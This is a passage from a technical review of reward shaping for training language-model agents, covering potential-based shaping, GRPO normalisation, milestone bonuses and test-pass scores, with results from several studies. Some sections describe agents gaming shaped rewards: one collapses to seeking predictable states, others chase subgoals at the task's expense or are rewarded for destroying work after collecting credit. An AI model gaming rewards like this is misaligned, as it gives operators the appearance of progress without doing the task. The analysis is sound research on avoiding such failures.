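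### Results on mathematics problems

On the longest synthetic mathematics problems (length 24), success-only training raised the model's accuracy from about 6% to 9.1%. Scoring each whole attempt by the points it reached gave 8.9%, and scoring it in four segments gave 19.1%. At this length, partial credit improved on success-only training only when the rewards also indicated which segment had made the progress.

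The 19.1% also depended on the ordinary outcome reward for success, which Fu and colleagues added to each segment's reward. Without it, the model reached only 6.3%, barely better than no training, even though partial credit is enough to identify the best policy according to the proposition. Fu and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward taught the model to format its answers and finish within the token limit.

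They also selected 382 hard problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 16 tries. They trained the model on these with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested it with a limit of about 16,000. With success-only training, the model scored 0.4%, since it had almost no successes to learn from. It scored 3.5% with progressive point matching and 1.2% with the best competing method, which gives the model the start of a solution as a hint. Removing the shortcutting rule lowered the score from 3.5% to 2.1%. But when they trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model scored 3.9% with the rule and 4.1% without it, so the evidence that the rule helps in practice is mixed.

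On easier competition problems, the advantage mostly disappears. On held-out problems from its training collection, the model scored 45.9% with progressive point matching and 44.1% with success-only GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 53.5% with progressive point matching and 56.0% with success-only GRPO.

### When no policy is certain to succeed

The assumption that some policy always succeeds is reasonable for mathematics problems. Nothing random happens between the model's output and its score, so a policy that writes out the reference solution always succeeds if the solution fits within the token limit. For an agent working on a live service, there may be no such policy, because commands time out and other people change the database.

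Suppose the web-service agent can get the health page to respond only by rebuilding the server. The rebuild works half the time, and then all four checks pass; otherwise, none do. If the agent leaves the server alone, it always finishes with three checks passing and the service down.

| Reward | Risky policy (rebuild) | Safe policy (leave it alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.5 | 0 |
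| Fraction of checks passing at the end | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When the reward is the fraction of checks passed, an agent that never restores the service scores higher than one that restores it half the time. No policy here succeeds with probability 1, so Proposition 4.1 does not apply.

A success bonus can restore the right order. If the agent gets an extra B for success, the risky policy earns 0.5(B + 1) on average and the safe one still earns 0.75, so the risky policy scores higher when B is greater than 0.5. This threshold depends on how often the rebuild works. If it works 10% of the time, B has to exceed 6.5, and if it works 1% of the time, B has to exceed 74.

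More generally, let p be the success rate of the better policy, q the success rate of the worse one, and f the highest fraction that a failed attempt can reach. The better policy earns at least p(B + 1), and the worse one at most q(B + 1) + (1 − q)f. The better policy is therefore sure to come out ahead if

p − q > f / (B + 1)

No finite bonus guarantees the right order for every pair of policies, because their success rates can be arbitrarily close. But with a bonus, a policy that is optimal for the combined reward has a success rate at most f/(B + 1) below that of the best policy.

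The reward in *Tev* has the same form. Dividing it by 0.25 gives Φ plus a bonus of 4, so with f close to 1, the agent could lose up to about 20 percentage points of success. A policy that always nearly finishes but never succeeds could score higher than one that succeeds in 19% of attempts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference can reverse in this way for policies with random outcomes, and they put the success rate of untrained open models on long tasks at roughly 10% or less. The reversal is therefore possible at the success rates where training starts, but only if another policy gets very far without ever succeeding.

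Even if some policy always succeeds, Proposition 4.1 covers only the optimal policy. An agent that has not found that policy may have to choose between the rebuild and the safe alternative, and scoring by the fraction of checks passed will push it towards the safe one. Setting the potential to zero when the episode ends preserves the ranking of all policies. Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the operator. Someone who can finish the repair by hand may prefer three working parts to an even chance of none, and in that case the fraction of checks passed describes the task better.

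A tight limit on tokens or turns can also make it impossible for an agent to be sure of succeeding. If no complete solution fits, the agent can only collect points. If a solution barely fits, the agent may learn to rush. Fu and colleagues found that the model they trained with 8,000 tokens often guessed an answer early and stopped. The model trained with 4,000 tokens never succeeded during training, so training never rewarded it for hurrying. When they later gave both models 16,000 tokens and eight tries per problem, the 4,000-token model solved 14.8% of the problems and the 8,000-token model solved 12.5%. With a single try, the 4,000-token model did slightly worse than the other.

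To reduce the pressure to rush, Fu and colleagues leave attempts that hit the token limit out of the training update. On the synthetic problems of length 24, this raised the score from 17.1% to 19.1%. For agents on long tasks, the same method could discard most of the useful attempts. In the group of eight from *Tev*, it would have discarded the complete warehouse and kept only the two incomplete ones that the agents submitted.

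## What shaping changes during policy-gradient training

If the potential is zero at terminal states, shaping does not change the ranking of policies, so the best policy stays the same. But a training program updates the policy using weights it computes from a few sampled attempts, not from the full ranking. Shaping can therefore change the updates a lot even when the best policy is unchanged, although rewards that look different can also produce identical updates.

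### The potential as a baseline

Take γ = 1 and count Φ as zero wherever the episode ends. From state sₜ onward, the shaping rewards telescope to 0 − Φ(sₜ). If Gₜ is the reward-to-go from the task alone, the shaped reward-to-go is therefore

Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The value of Φ(sₜ) is fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so it acts as a baseline, and subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. To see why, write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. The update for an action is its weight times ∇log π(a|s), the direction in which the model's parameters have to move to make that action more probable. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, the potential contributes

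−Φ(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a push of the same strength on every action cancels on average. It does not cancel exactly in a single batch, and this noise is the only thing that shaping changes. (PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch and limit their size, and the identity is exact only for the first of them.)

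Shaping can make the policy-gradient update more or less noisy. Suppose three checks pass on the web service, and the agent succeeds from there half the time, for a reward of 1. Without shaping, the weight is 1 or 0, and its average square, which largely determines the noise, is 0.5. If Φ is the number of passing checks, the weight becomes −2 or −3, and the average square rises to 6.5. If each check counts for only 1/6, Φ is 0.5, the weight is 0.5 or −0.5, and the average square falls to 0.25. The same four checks can therefore multiply the noise by 13 or halve it, depending on their scale. The best scale brings Φ close to the reward the agent can still expect.

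The earlier web-service attempt has shaping rewards of 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2, so its rewards-to-go are 0, −1, −2, −1 and −2. The command that broke the migration and the command that fixed the code both get −2, because two checks were passing before each of them. In a failed attempt, exact shaping therefore gives every action a weight that depends on how much progress the agent had already made, and does not single out the mistake.

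### Shaping and the critic

PPO usually builds its advantages from temporal-difference errors, which measure how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic's estimate V(s) predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

On the shaped task, the correct estimate is V − Φ. With that critic, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This equals the original error, so every advantage is unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the equality is exact only if Φ is zero at true endings, the algorithm bootstraps correctly at the time limit, and nothing rescales the rewards.

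Shaping therefore has no effect on PPO once the critic is accurate, so any benefit has to come before then. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial values. Suppose two learners store their values in tables and see the same experience. One gets the shaped reward and starts with every value at zero, while the other gets only the task reward and starts with the value Φ(s) in each state s. By the calculation above, their first errors are equal, so they make equal corrections and their values still differ by Φ. The same holds after every later step. A potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, and it speeds up learning to the extent that the guess is good.

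The equivalence is looser for a neural network. The network has to learn V − Φ from its input, and Φ may depend on facts missing from that input, such as the result of a state check that never appears in the transcript. This could help, because Φ supplies information the critic lacks, or hurt, because V − Φ is harder to predict. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two window sizes in their grid worlds to find out which effect was larger, but window size made no detectable difference to the benefit of shaping.

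### When each attempt gets a single score

Basic GRPO uses one normalised score per attempt instead of rewards-to-go, as *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) describes for agents that repair code.

With a zeroed terminal potential, shaping changes the total reward of attempt i from Rᵢ to Rᵢ − Φ(s₀). All attempts in the group start from the same prompt and the same files, so Φ(s₀) is the same for each. The group mean μ falls by that amount too, and

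(Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)) − (μ − Φ(s₀)) = Rᵢ − μ

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the standard deviation either, so each advantage is the same as it would have been without shaping. Running the state checks after every command therefore has no effect on the trained model.

The previous section's four web-service attempts ended with 0, 2, 3 and 4 checks passing. If the terminal potential is set to zero, their returns are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the terminal potential is kept, the returns are 0, 2, 3 and 5, and the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. The failed attempts now have different advantages, but the one that stopped with three checks passing has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. When the training program compares only whole attempts, partial credit can have an effect only if shaping changes the differences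 between their returns, but the general guarantee of policy invariance requires those differences to stay the same.

### When each turn gets its own reward

The cancellation depends on summing rewards over the whole attempt. If the training program weights each turn by its reward-to-go, the potential acts as a baseline Φ(sₜ) that varies from turn to turn. This changes individual updates but not their average. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is similar, but it subtracts the mean step reward from each step's reward before summing. If that mean is positive, the subtraction lowers the sum more for longer attempts, so the weights also favour short ones.

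A different option is to weight each turn by its own reward alone. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, combines such a weight with the ordinary one:

advantage of a step = advantage of the attempt + α × (normalised reward of the step)

The normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards over all steps of all attempts in the group.

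Weighting each command only by its own step reward assigns credit much more precisely when the step rewards are potential differences. If the terminal potential keeps its measured value, the five commands on the web service get rewards of 1, 1, −1, 1 and 1, and only the one that broke the migration gets a negative reward. But the rewards no longer telescope, because the training program never adds them up. A command that makes one check pass and ruins the chance of passing the others still gets a positive weight, and the later losses fall on other commands. Setting the terminal potential to zero is also no longer harmless, because it would give the last command, which fixed the code, a reward of −2, the lowest in the attempt.

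A turn's own shaped reward is the right weight for that turn when the potential Φ(s) is the return that the current policy can expect from s. The shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then the temporal-difference error of a perfect critic, and its average for an action is exactly that action's advantage. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a potential from the group of attempts. It finds states that several attempts passed through, uses the returns of those attempts to estimate each state's potential, and derives each action's advantage from the difference in potential between neighbouring states. An action in a failed attempt can then get credit for reaching a state from which other attempts succeeded. The paper reports strong results on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method presumably needs at least one success in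 the group, since otherwise every estimate would be zero.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason for dividing by the group's standard deviation. For rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, they prove that the spread of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply the objective for that prompt can curve. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore takes larger steps where the objective is flatter. On mathematics problems, the division improved the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle phase. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no statistically significant difference between the ways of normalising. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some implementations leave the division out.

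With 0/1 rewards, a group of failures has no spread and produces no update. Partial credit changes that. Suppose four attempts fail and earn credits of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These are about as large as the advantages in a group with a real success. If the developer decides that the credits are too influential and divides them all by ten, the advantages stay the same, because any factor c cancels:

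(cRᵢ − cμ) / (cσ) = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, these credits would have to be roughly 10,000 times smaller before the advantages fell noticeably.

When one attempt in a group succeeds, the credits have almost no effect on the advantages. If three failures earn 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and a fourth attempt earns 1, the failures get advantages of −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. Small credits therefore have their full effect when no attempt succeeds, which is most of the time early in training on long tasks. The size of the success bonus makes no difference in those groups. If the credits measure real progress, this lets the agent learn from failures. But dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies any other difference in reward between failed attempts just as much, including one caused by a test that passes at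 random.

### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied what happens when the amplified difference is something other than progress. Wang tested 74 training configurations and registered predictions about the results before the runs finished. Most of the configurations use ALFWorld, where the agent has up to 50 steps and receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the agent also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score.

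The changes telescope, so they can alter the return by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. This bound did not limit their effect on training, because the software treated every step as a separate sample and weighted it by its own normalised reward. It computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 for four attempts. Pooling the steps also allows larger advantages, because the largest possible normalised value among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four attempts and about 14 for 200 steps. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed.

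All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division by the standard deviation collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 34% success at step 25 of training but fell to 0% by step 85. By then its predictions were always right, and it used all 50 steps of every game without finishing the task. The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that seeks predictable situations succeeds less often, which produces more groups without a success, and in those groups the prediction reward dominates. The paper's title refers to the puzzle of why a creature that tries to avoid surprises does not simply stay in a dark room.

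Shrinking the coefficient did not help. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the amplified advantages stayed between 7.2 and 9.1 with no trend, and the final success rate was 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation helped. Each row of the table gives the results of one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, tested on 140 games after training.

| Prediction reward | How the program computed advantages | Success |
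|---|---|---|
| No | Subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Yes | Same | 0.7% |
| Yes | Subtracted the mean only | 52.9% |
| No | Subtracted the mean only | 57.9% |
| Yes | Divided, but dropped groups without a success | 40.7% |
| Yes | Normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution at 0.1 | 27.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, and two more baseline runs scored 40.7% and 48.6%. The run without the division averaged 51.6% over the last six checks during training, and the baseline averaged 49.5%, so the prediction reward had no measurable effect without the division. The last row is relevant to the formula for graphical interfaces above, which also multiplies by a coefficient after normalising. Here that prevented the collapse, but the agent still ended up well below the baseline.

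Other algorithms still learned with the same reward. PPO reached 37.5%, and a method that normalises over the whole batch instead of each group reached 48.4%, against 55.2% for its own baseline. This suggests that the problem is dividing by the spread of a small group. On WebShop, success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% with the prediction reward and recovered to 59.4% when the division was removed. Task scores only need to vary less than the extra reward for this failure to occur. It does not require groups in which every attempt scores zero, since WebShop gives graded scores.

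The timing of these changes also mattered. When Wang removed the division from an agent that had already collapsed, it stayed at 0% for 50 more training steps, because the task reward has nothing to reinforce when an agent never succeeds. Fading out the prediction reward early, while the agent was still improving, avoided the collapse and led to 40.1%.

These results have an important limit for anyone who rewards milestones, because no run rewarded milestones with potential differences. The potential scored the agent's own predictions, so the agent could raise it by going where nothing surprising happens, without making progress on the task. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem does not cover a potential that depends on the policy in this way. Suppose four failed attempts at the web-service task take 160 steps in total, and 12 of those steps make a new check pass while none breaks one. Pooling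 would give those 12 steps an advantage of about 3.5 and the others about −0.3, whether a check earns 1 point or 0.01. If the checks are sound, this would strongly reinforce useful steps.

Wang's control with random potentials shows what unsound checks might do. Its rewards varied as much as the prediction rewards, but the agent could not influence them. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the baseline. Amplified noise therefore lowered success, but only rewards that the agent could control reduced it to zero. The evidence comes from a single family of models, with about a quarter of the usual amount of training and mostly one run per configuration.

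*IG-Search* (2026) reports that a reward for each step can work inside GRPO, even when every attempt in a group fails. Its agent answers questions with a search engine and gets credit for each query according to how much information the query gained. The reward therefore favours more informative searches even among failed attempts, whereas Wang's favoured predictable surroundings. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of questions exactly right on average, a small gain of 1.6 points over the best method that scored only whole attempts.

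### A potential that helped PPO

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a similar signal as an explicit potential and train with PPO. Their agent can search Wikipedia up to four times before it answers a question. After each turn, a teacher model reads the transcript so far, and Φ is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answers. The turn earns

α[Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before it)]

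A search that finds the relevant passage raises Φ, and a misleading one lowers it. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent's model, and the training program replaces it with a newer copy every 200 updates. Xie and colleagues choose α so that a typical turn earns or loses about 0.2, while a correct final answer earns 1.

They derive the same baseline as above. With γ = 1 and Φ = 0 at the end, shaping changes the return from every token in a turn by the same amount, −αΦ(before the turn). This could be a good baseline because the teacher's score uses the correct answer, which PPO's critic is not given.

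The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for the final answer only | 28.5% |
| PPO, reward for the final answer only | 37.3% |
| PPO, with a fixed bonus for each working tool call | 29.5% |
| PPO, with the teacher's potential | 41.7% |
| Same, but paying only for new highs in Φ | 35.2% |
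| Same, with a different 4-billion-parameter model as teacher | 30.0% |
| Same, with a different 8-billion-parameter model as teacher | 29.0% |

The gain over PPO was largest on questions that require combining several facts. On one such set, MuSiQue, the score rose from 8.9% to 17.1%. Four other models also improved, by 7% to 34% of their PPO scores. Scoring with the teacher added about 12% to the computation. The fixed bonus for tool calls, which is not a potential difference, made PPO worse. Xie and colleagues did not test their potential in GRPO.

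It is less certain that the improvement came from policy-invariant shaping. The proof requires Φ to be zero at the end of every attempt, and Xie and colleagues write that subtracting a constant can always ensure this. That works only if all attempts end with the same Φ, and the teacher's confidence will generally differ between them. Their pseudocode for the reward takes plain differences in Φ and never sets the last value to zero. If the training runs did the same, each attempt's return included αΦ(last state), and the agent earned some reward for gathering good evidence even when it answered wrongly. Part of the gain would then have come from a changed objective.

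The strength of the shaping also mattered, unlike in Wang's experiments. When Xie and colleagues adjusted α to keep the average turn reward between 0.05 and 0.3, three models improved by 7% to 12%. When they kept it between 0.3 and 1, one model improved by 3%, one stayed level and one got 3% worse.

The choice of teacher had the largest effect. If Φ were set to zero at the end of each episode, the 1999 theorem would apply equally to all three teachers, since it allows any fixed Φ. But the agent scored seven or eight points lower with either outside teacher than with unshaped PPO, although both teachers were at least as good at the task as the agent's own model. Xie and colleagues conclude that the teacher has to behave like the agent, because a passage that makes another model more confident may not help the agent find the answer.

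## Rewarding a milestone once or tracking whether it still holds

Xie and colleagues' search agent did worse when it earned reward only for new highs in the potential than when it also lost reward for every fall. A developer who uses state checks has a similar choice. If the web-service agent earns a point for migrating the database and its next command breaks the migration, the developer can let the agent keep the point or take it back. Either way, the agent can't earn more by repeatedly breaking and redoing the migration, but the choice affects what it learns about progress that doesn't last.

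### The two rules

Each milestone i has a weight wᵢ, and cᵢ(s) is 1 if the milestone's state check passes in state s and 0 if it fails.

- A first-achievement bonus gives wᵢ the first time that milestone i is reached in an episode. Later changes in the check have no effect, and a check that passes from the start earns nothing.
- A current-state potential difference gives wᵢ whenever cᵢ changes from 0 to 1 and subtracts wᵢ whenever it changes from 1 to 0.

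With weights of 1 and γ = 1, the web-service attempt earns the following.

| Step | Checks passing | First-achievement bonus | Current-state difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrects the configuration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Migrates the database | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Breaks the migration | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Return if the episode stops here | | 2 | 1 |
| 4. Repairs the migration | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Fixes the code | 3 | 1 | 1 |
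| Return after step 5 | | 3 | 3 |

*COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, uses a harsher rule in which part of each turn's reward is 0.1 times the gap between that turn's test-pass rate and the best earlier rate. Applied to these counts, the rule would penalise step 3, add nothing for the repair, and penalise the agent again for every further turn below the best rate.

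### A potential on past achievements

The first-achievement bonus is also a potential difference. Let M be the set of milestones that have held at any time so far in the episode, including at the start, and let Ψ(M) be their total weight. A new milestone raises Ψ by its weight, and Ψ never falls because M never shrinks. With γ = 1, the bonus at each step is Ψ(M′) − Ψ(M), where M′ is the set after the step, and the bonuses telescope to Ψ(Mₙ) − Ψ(M₀).

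The current-state differences telescope to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). At the start of the episode Ψ and Φ are equal, so the bonuses exceed the current-state differences by

Ψ(Mₙ) − Φ(sₙ)

This is the total weight of the milestones that held at some point but don't hold at the end. In the table it is 1 after step 3 and 0 after step 5.

Ψ isn't a function of the environment state, since two identical databases can have different histories. The training program has to keep a list of past achievements and treat it as part of the state, like the record of collected flags in the 1999 grid world. The policy-invariance theorem then applies, but only if Ψ counts as zero when the episode ends, which would take back every bonus on the last step. A bonus that the agent keeps is a retained terminal potential, so it has no such guarantee. (With γ below 1, the exact form is γΨ(M′) − Ψ(M).)

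Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that one-time bonuses stop the agent from accumulating reward by repetition but can still change which trajectories it prefers. Suppose the developer adds a one-point bonus for backing up the database. Two agents restore the service and earn the same task reward, but only one makes a backup. The bonus puts that agent a point ahead, which is a mistake if the operator doesn't care about backups.

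They also warn that a bonus repeated at every step can favour long attempts. Hu and colleagues saw this with language agents. When they replaced the change in Φ with Φ itself, weighting each turn by its own reward alone, more attempts ran out of context before submitting. The effect on test scores was small. On 18 test tasks with five tries each, a 9-billion-parameter model seems to have solved two tasks after training with the change in Φ and one after training with Φ itself.

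### Work that breaks something before improving it

A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does, and the tests often fail until it is finished. Suppose the web service passes three checks, and its health page can respond only after a refactor that temporarily breaks the tests. With γ = 1, an agent that completes the refactor ends with four points under either rule.

The rules differ for an agent that may not finish. Let p be its chance of finishing, and suppose that otherwise it stops with the tests broken and two checks passing. The current-state rule gives it 4p + 2(1 − p) on average, compared with 3 for leaving the code alone, so the refactor is worth starting only if p is above 1/2. With first-achievement bonuses it gets 3 + p, so the refactor is always worth starting. A success reward of B points lowers the current-state threshold to

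p > 1 / (2 + B)

In *Tev*, the reward for success is four times the whole progress score. With four equal checks, B is 16 and the threshold is about 6%. Giving progress a small weight therefore removes most of the discouragement, though perhaps not enough early in training, when agents rarely finish a task.

This problem also occurs in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the progress lost is physical distance. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark in which the main reward is the change in the character's horizontal position. On one level, the path to the exit leads backwards, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back and regain the lost ground. When training their own agents, they instead rewarded increases in the furthest position reached so far in the episode, which in effect gives a bonus the first time the agent reaches each position.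 They report a sizable improvement, without giving a figure, and note that the new reward still gives the agent no information about when or how to go back.

This is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found, and discounting may explain part of the difference. With γ at 0.99 and about 15 steps per second, a point regained ten seconds after it was lost offsets only 22% of the loss. The exact potential difference would have cancelled the loss completely. The tasks also differ, because a Sonic player has to go backwards on some levels, whereas a misleading search result is usually just a mistake.

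### Milestones that should stop holding

Some milestones are only useful for a while. Suppose the web-service agent has to back up the database before migrating it, then delete the backup at the end because the backup contains customer data. If a state check is "a backup exists", the current-state rule gives the agent a point for creating the backup and takes the point away when the agent deletes it. If the success reward is also 1, the agent gains a point for finishing the task but loses the backup point, so it has no reason to delete the backup. With a first-achievement bonus, the agent keeps the backup point after the deletion. Household games have the same problem, since "the agent is holding the mug" has to become false when the agent puts the mug on the shelf.

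A developer who still wants to penalise real losses can rewrite the check as "a backup exists or the migration is complete". Fu and colleagues' shortcutting rule similarly counts an intermediate result as reached if the agent has reached everything that depends on it. To screen for the problem before training, Hu and colleagues accept a task only if Φ rises to 1 along a reference solution without falling, and equals 1 exactly when the strict verifier would accept the files. A task with a separate check for a temporary backup would fail this screening.

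### Destroying work, and stopping to protect it

First-achievement bonuses give the agent no reason to preserve what it has built. It can migrate the database, collect the bonus and then delete the database. It also loses no reward for breaking things that worked from the start.

A less obvious failure occurs when fixes undo each other. Suppose one setting makes the tests pass and another makes the health page respond, but each makes the other check fail. An agent that tries both settings in turn reaches all four milestones without ever restoring the service, so Ψ is at its maximum. Fu and colleagues argued for keeping the terminal potential on the assumption that only success has the highest potential. That assumption fails here, so only a separate success reward distinguishes this attempt from a real repair.

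The current-state rule handles both cases. In *Tev*, an agent that overwrites a correct table with a corrupted one gets a negative reward for that turn. The loss can be larger than the credit for one milestone, because each part of the work scores no higher than the lowest-scoring part it depends on. If the agent corrupts the sales records, it also loses its credit for the totals calculated from them. *Event2Reward* (2026), which trains robots with a learned progress score, requires the score to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved, so that the action responsible doesn't earn a positive shaping reward.

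The penalty doesn't always discourage the harmful command during training. With the terminal potential retained, the five rewards-to-go in the web-service attempt are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The command that broke the migration gets 1, because the rewards for later commands outweigh its penalty, and the repair gets 2. Hu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward-to-go at the same turn, so the sign of the final weight depends on the other attempts' rewards-to-go. *SHAPE* (2026) criticises a related bonus for reasoning models, the final outcome minus the current potential, because it can reward a model for recovering from problems it caused.

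Taking points back can also make an agent stop early. In the earlier example of a server rebuild that works half the time, scoring the final checks favoured leaving the server alone with three checks passing. With first-achievement bonuses, an agent that gets those three checks to pass and then rebuilds earns 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for stopping. But rebuilding would still earn 3.01 on average if it worked once in a hundred attempts and destroyed the server in the rest. Taking that risk may be acceptable in a disposable sandbox, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but it is a bad habit to teach an agent that will work on live services.

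### Sharing a milestone's reward among earlier actions

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, reward milestones without subtracting anything for their loss. Their method, BEACON, divides each attempt into segments that end when a program detects a milestone, such as picking up or heating an object in ALFWorld. If a segment ends with a milestone at step tₖ, the action at step t in that segment gets

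rₜ = R × 0.95^(tₖ − t)

where R is a fixed milestone reward. Actions after the last milestone get zero. The training program subtracts the average reward per step in that segment, taken over the attempts in the group that reached the milestone. It then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for final success.

In the web-service attempt, the command that breaks the migration belongs to a segment that ends with a milestone. With R = 1, the command gets 0.95 if the detector counts the repair as a milestone, and about 0.90 if the next milestone is the fixed code. (The formula doesn't limit a milestone to its first occurrence, so a detector that fires again triggers another reward.) In the 0.90 case, if the other seven attempts in the group went from the migration to fixing the code in one step, subtracting the average leaves the harmful command with about −0.09. A harmless command in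 the same position would get the same value.

Any further discouragement has to come from the final outcome. Without the GRPO term, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where milestones are closer to actual success, the score fell less, from 75.6% to 67.9%.

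The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO is a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, and ScienceWorld is a text game about laboratory experiments.

| Test | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |
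| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |

These gains are large, but they come from one random seed and 128 test samples per evaluation. The figures for long tasks are also identical to those for a single task type, which involves two objects, so they may reflect that type more than task length.

One ablation gives a rough idea of the noise. With a decay factor of 1 instead of 0.95, every action in a completed segment earns R, which is also the average, so only the GRPO advantage is left. This variant scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, close to GRPO, but 64.1% on WebShop, seven points above GRPO. Either the code differs from the published formula or single runs can vary by that much.

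### A learned progress score for web tasks

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use differences in a learned potential. In their method, MiRA, a large model divides each web task into subgoals, such as opening the order history and finding the latest order. A second model, P, reads the task, the agent's past actions and the current page, and predicts progress between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is

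r + 0.3 × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

P learns from labels based on the number of subgoals completed so far, interpolated linearly between completions. For example, if an attempt with three subgoals completes one at step 2 and another at step 4, and ends at step 9, its label is 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4, then rises linearly to 1 at step 9.

These labels never fall, and they come only from successful attempts. Had the web-service agent gone on to succeed at step 6, the labels would have risen from 0.5 after step 2 to 0.75 after step 5, and the command that broke the migration would have counted as about 0.08 of progress. The agent loses reward only if P predicts a lower value after the damage. This is possible because P's input includes the current page, but its training labels include no examples of a loss. Even when P does fall, the agent keeps about 65% of a gain that it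 loses ten steps later, because the formula uses the plain difference in P while rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step.

MiRA also has a critic that estimates the chance of final success. Wang, Gooding and colleagues argue that training this critic on success alone keeps the shaping from distorting the objective. But shaping drops out of the advantages only when the potential is subtracted from the critic's estimates. MiRA doesn't subtract P, so the shaping influences the policy throughout training. On validation tasks, success was 30.9% without shaping and 36.4% with the shaping coefficient at 0.3, but fell to 28.5% at 0.5 and 25.5% at 0.8. The researchers attribute the decline to agents pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task.

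The main test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a code-hosting service. A 12-billion-parameter model succeeded on 30.9% of the tasks after imitating demonstrations, 35.1% after training with the earlier reinforcement-learning method WebRL, and 43.0% after training with MiRA. Without the learned potential P, MiRA reached about 35%, so P seems to account for most of its advantage over WebRL.

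The agent got stuck midway in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after imitation alone, but it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31% of attempts. Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw the same increase in other trained agents and attribute it to the reward for ending an attempt successfully. In about 40% of successful validation attempts, the checker judged at least one subgoal incomplete. A fixed bonus for each subgoal would therefore have given those attempts less reward than successful attempts that completed every subgoal.

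## The fraction of tests passed as a potential

For web tasks, Wang, Gooding and colleagues had to train a model to estimate progress. A code repository usually comes with a ready-made progress score, its test suite. Let oₜ(s) be 1 if test t passes in repository state s and 0 if it fails, and let the weights wₜ add up to 1. Then

Φ(s) = Σ wₜ oₜ(s)

is a potential between 0 and 1. With equal weights it is the fraction of tests that pass. Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before a correct fix and pass after it. The others are pass-to-pass tests, which pass from the start and have to keep passing.

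Developers who use test results as partial credit usually keep the terminal potential, which gives up policy invariance. The weights then become part of the objective, and the agent can learn the wrong behavior if they are badly chosen.

### When to run the tests

The training program can run the test suite once at the end, after every edit, or whenever the agent runs its own tests. With γ = 1, the differences in potential add up to the same total in all three cases, so the timing affects only which commands get the reward.

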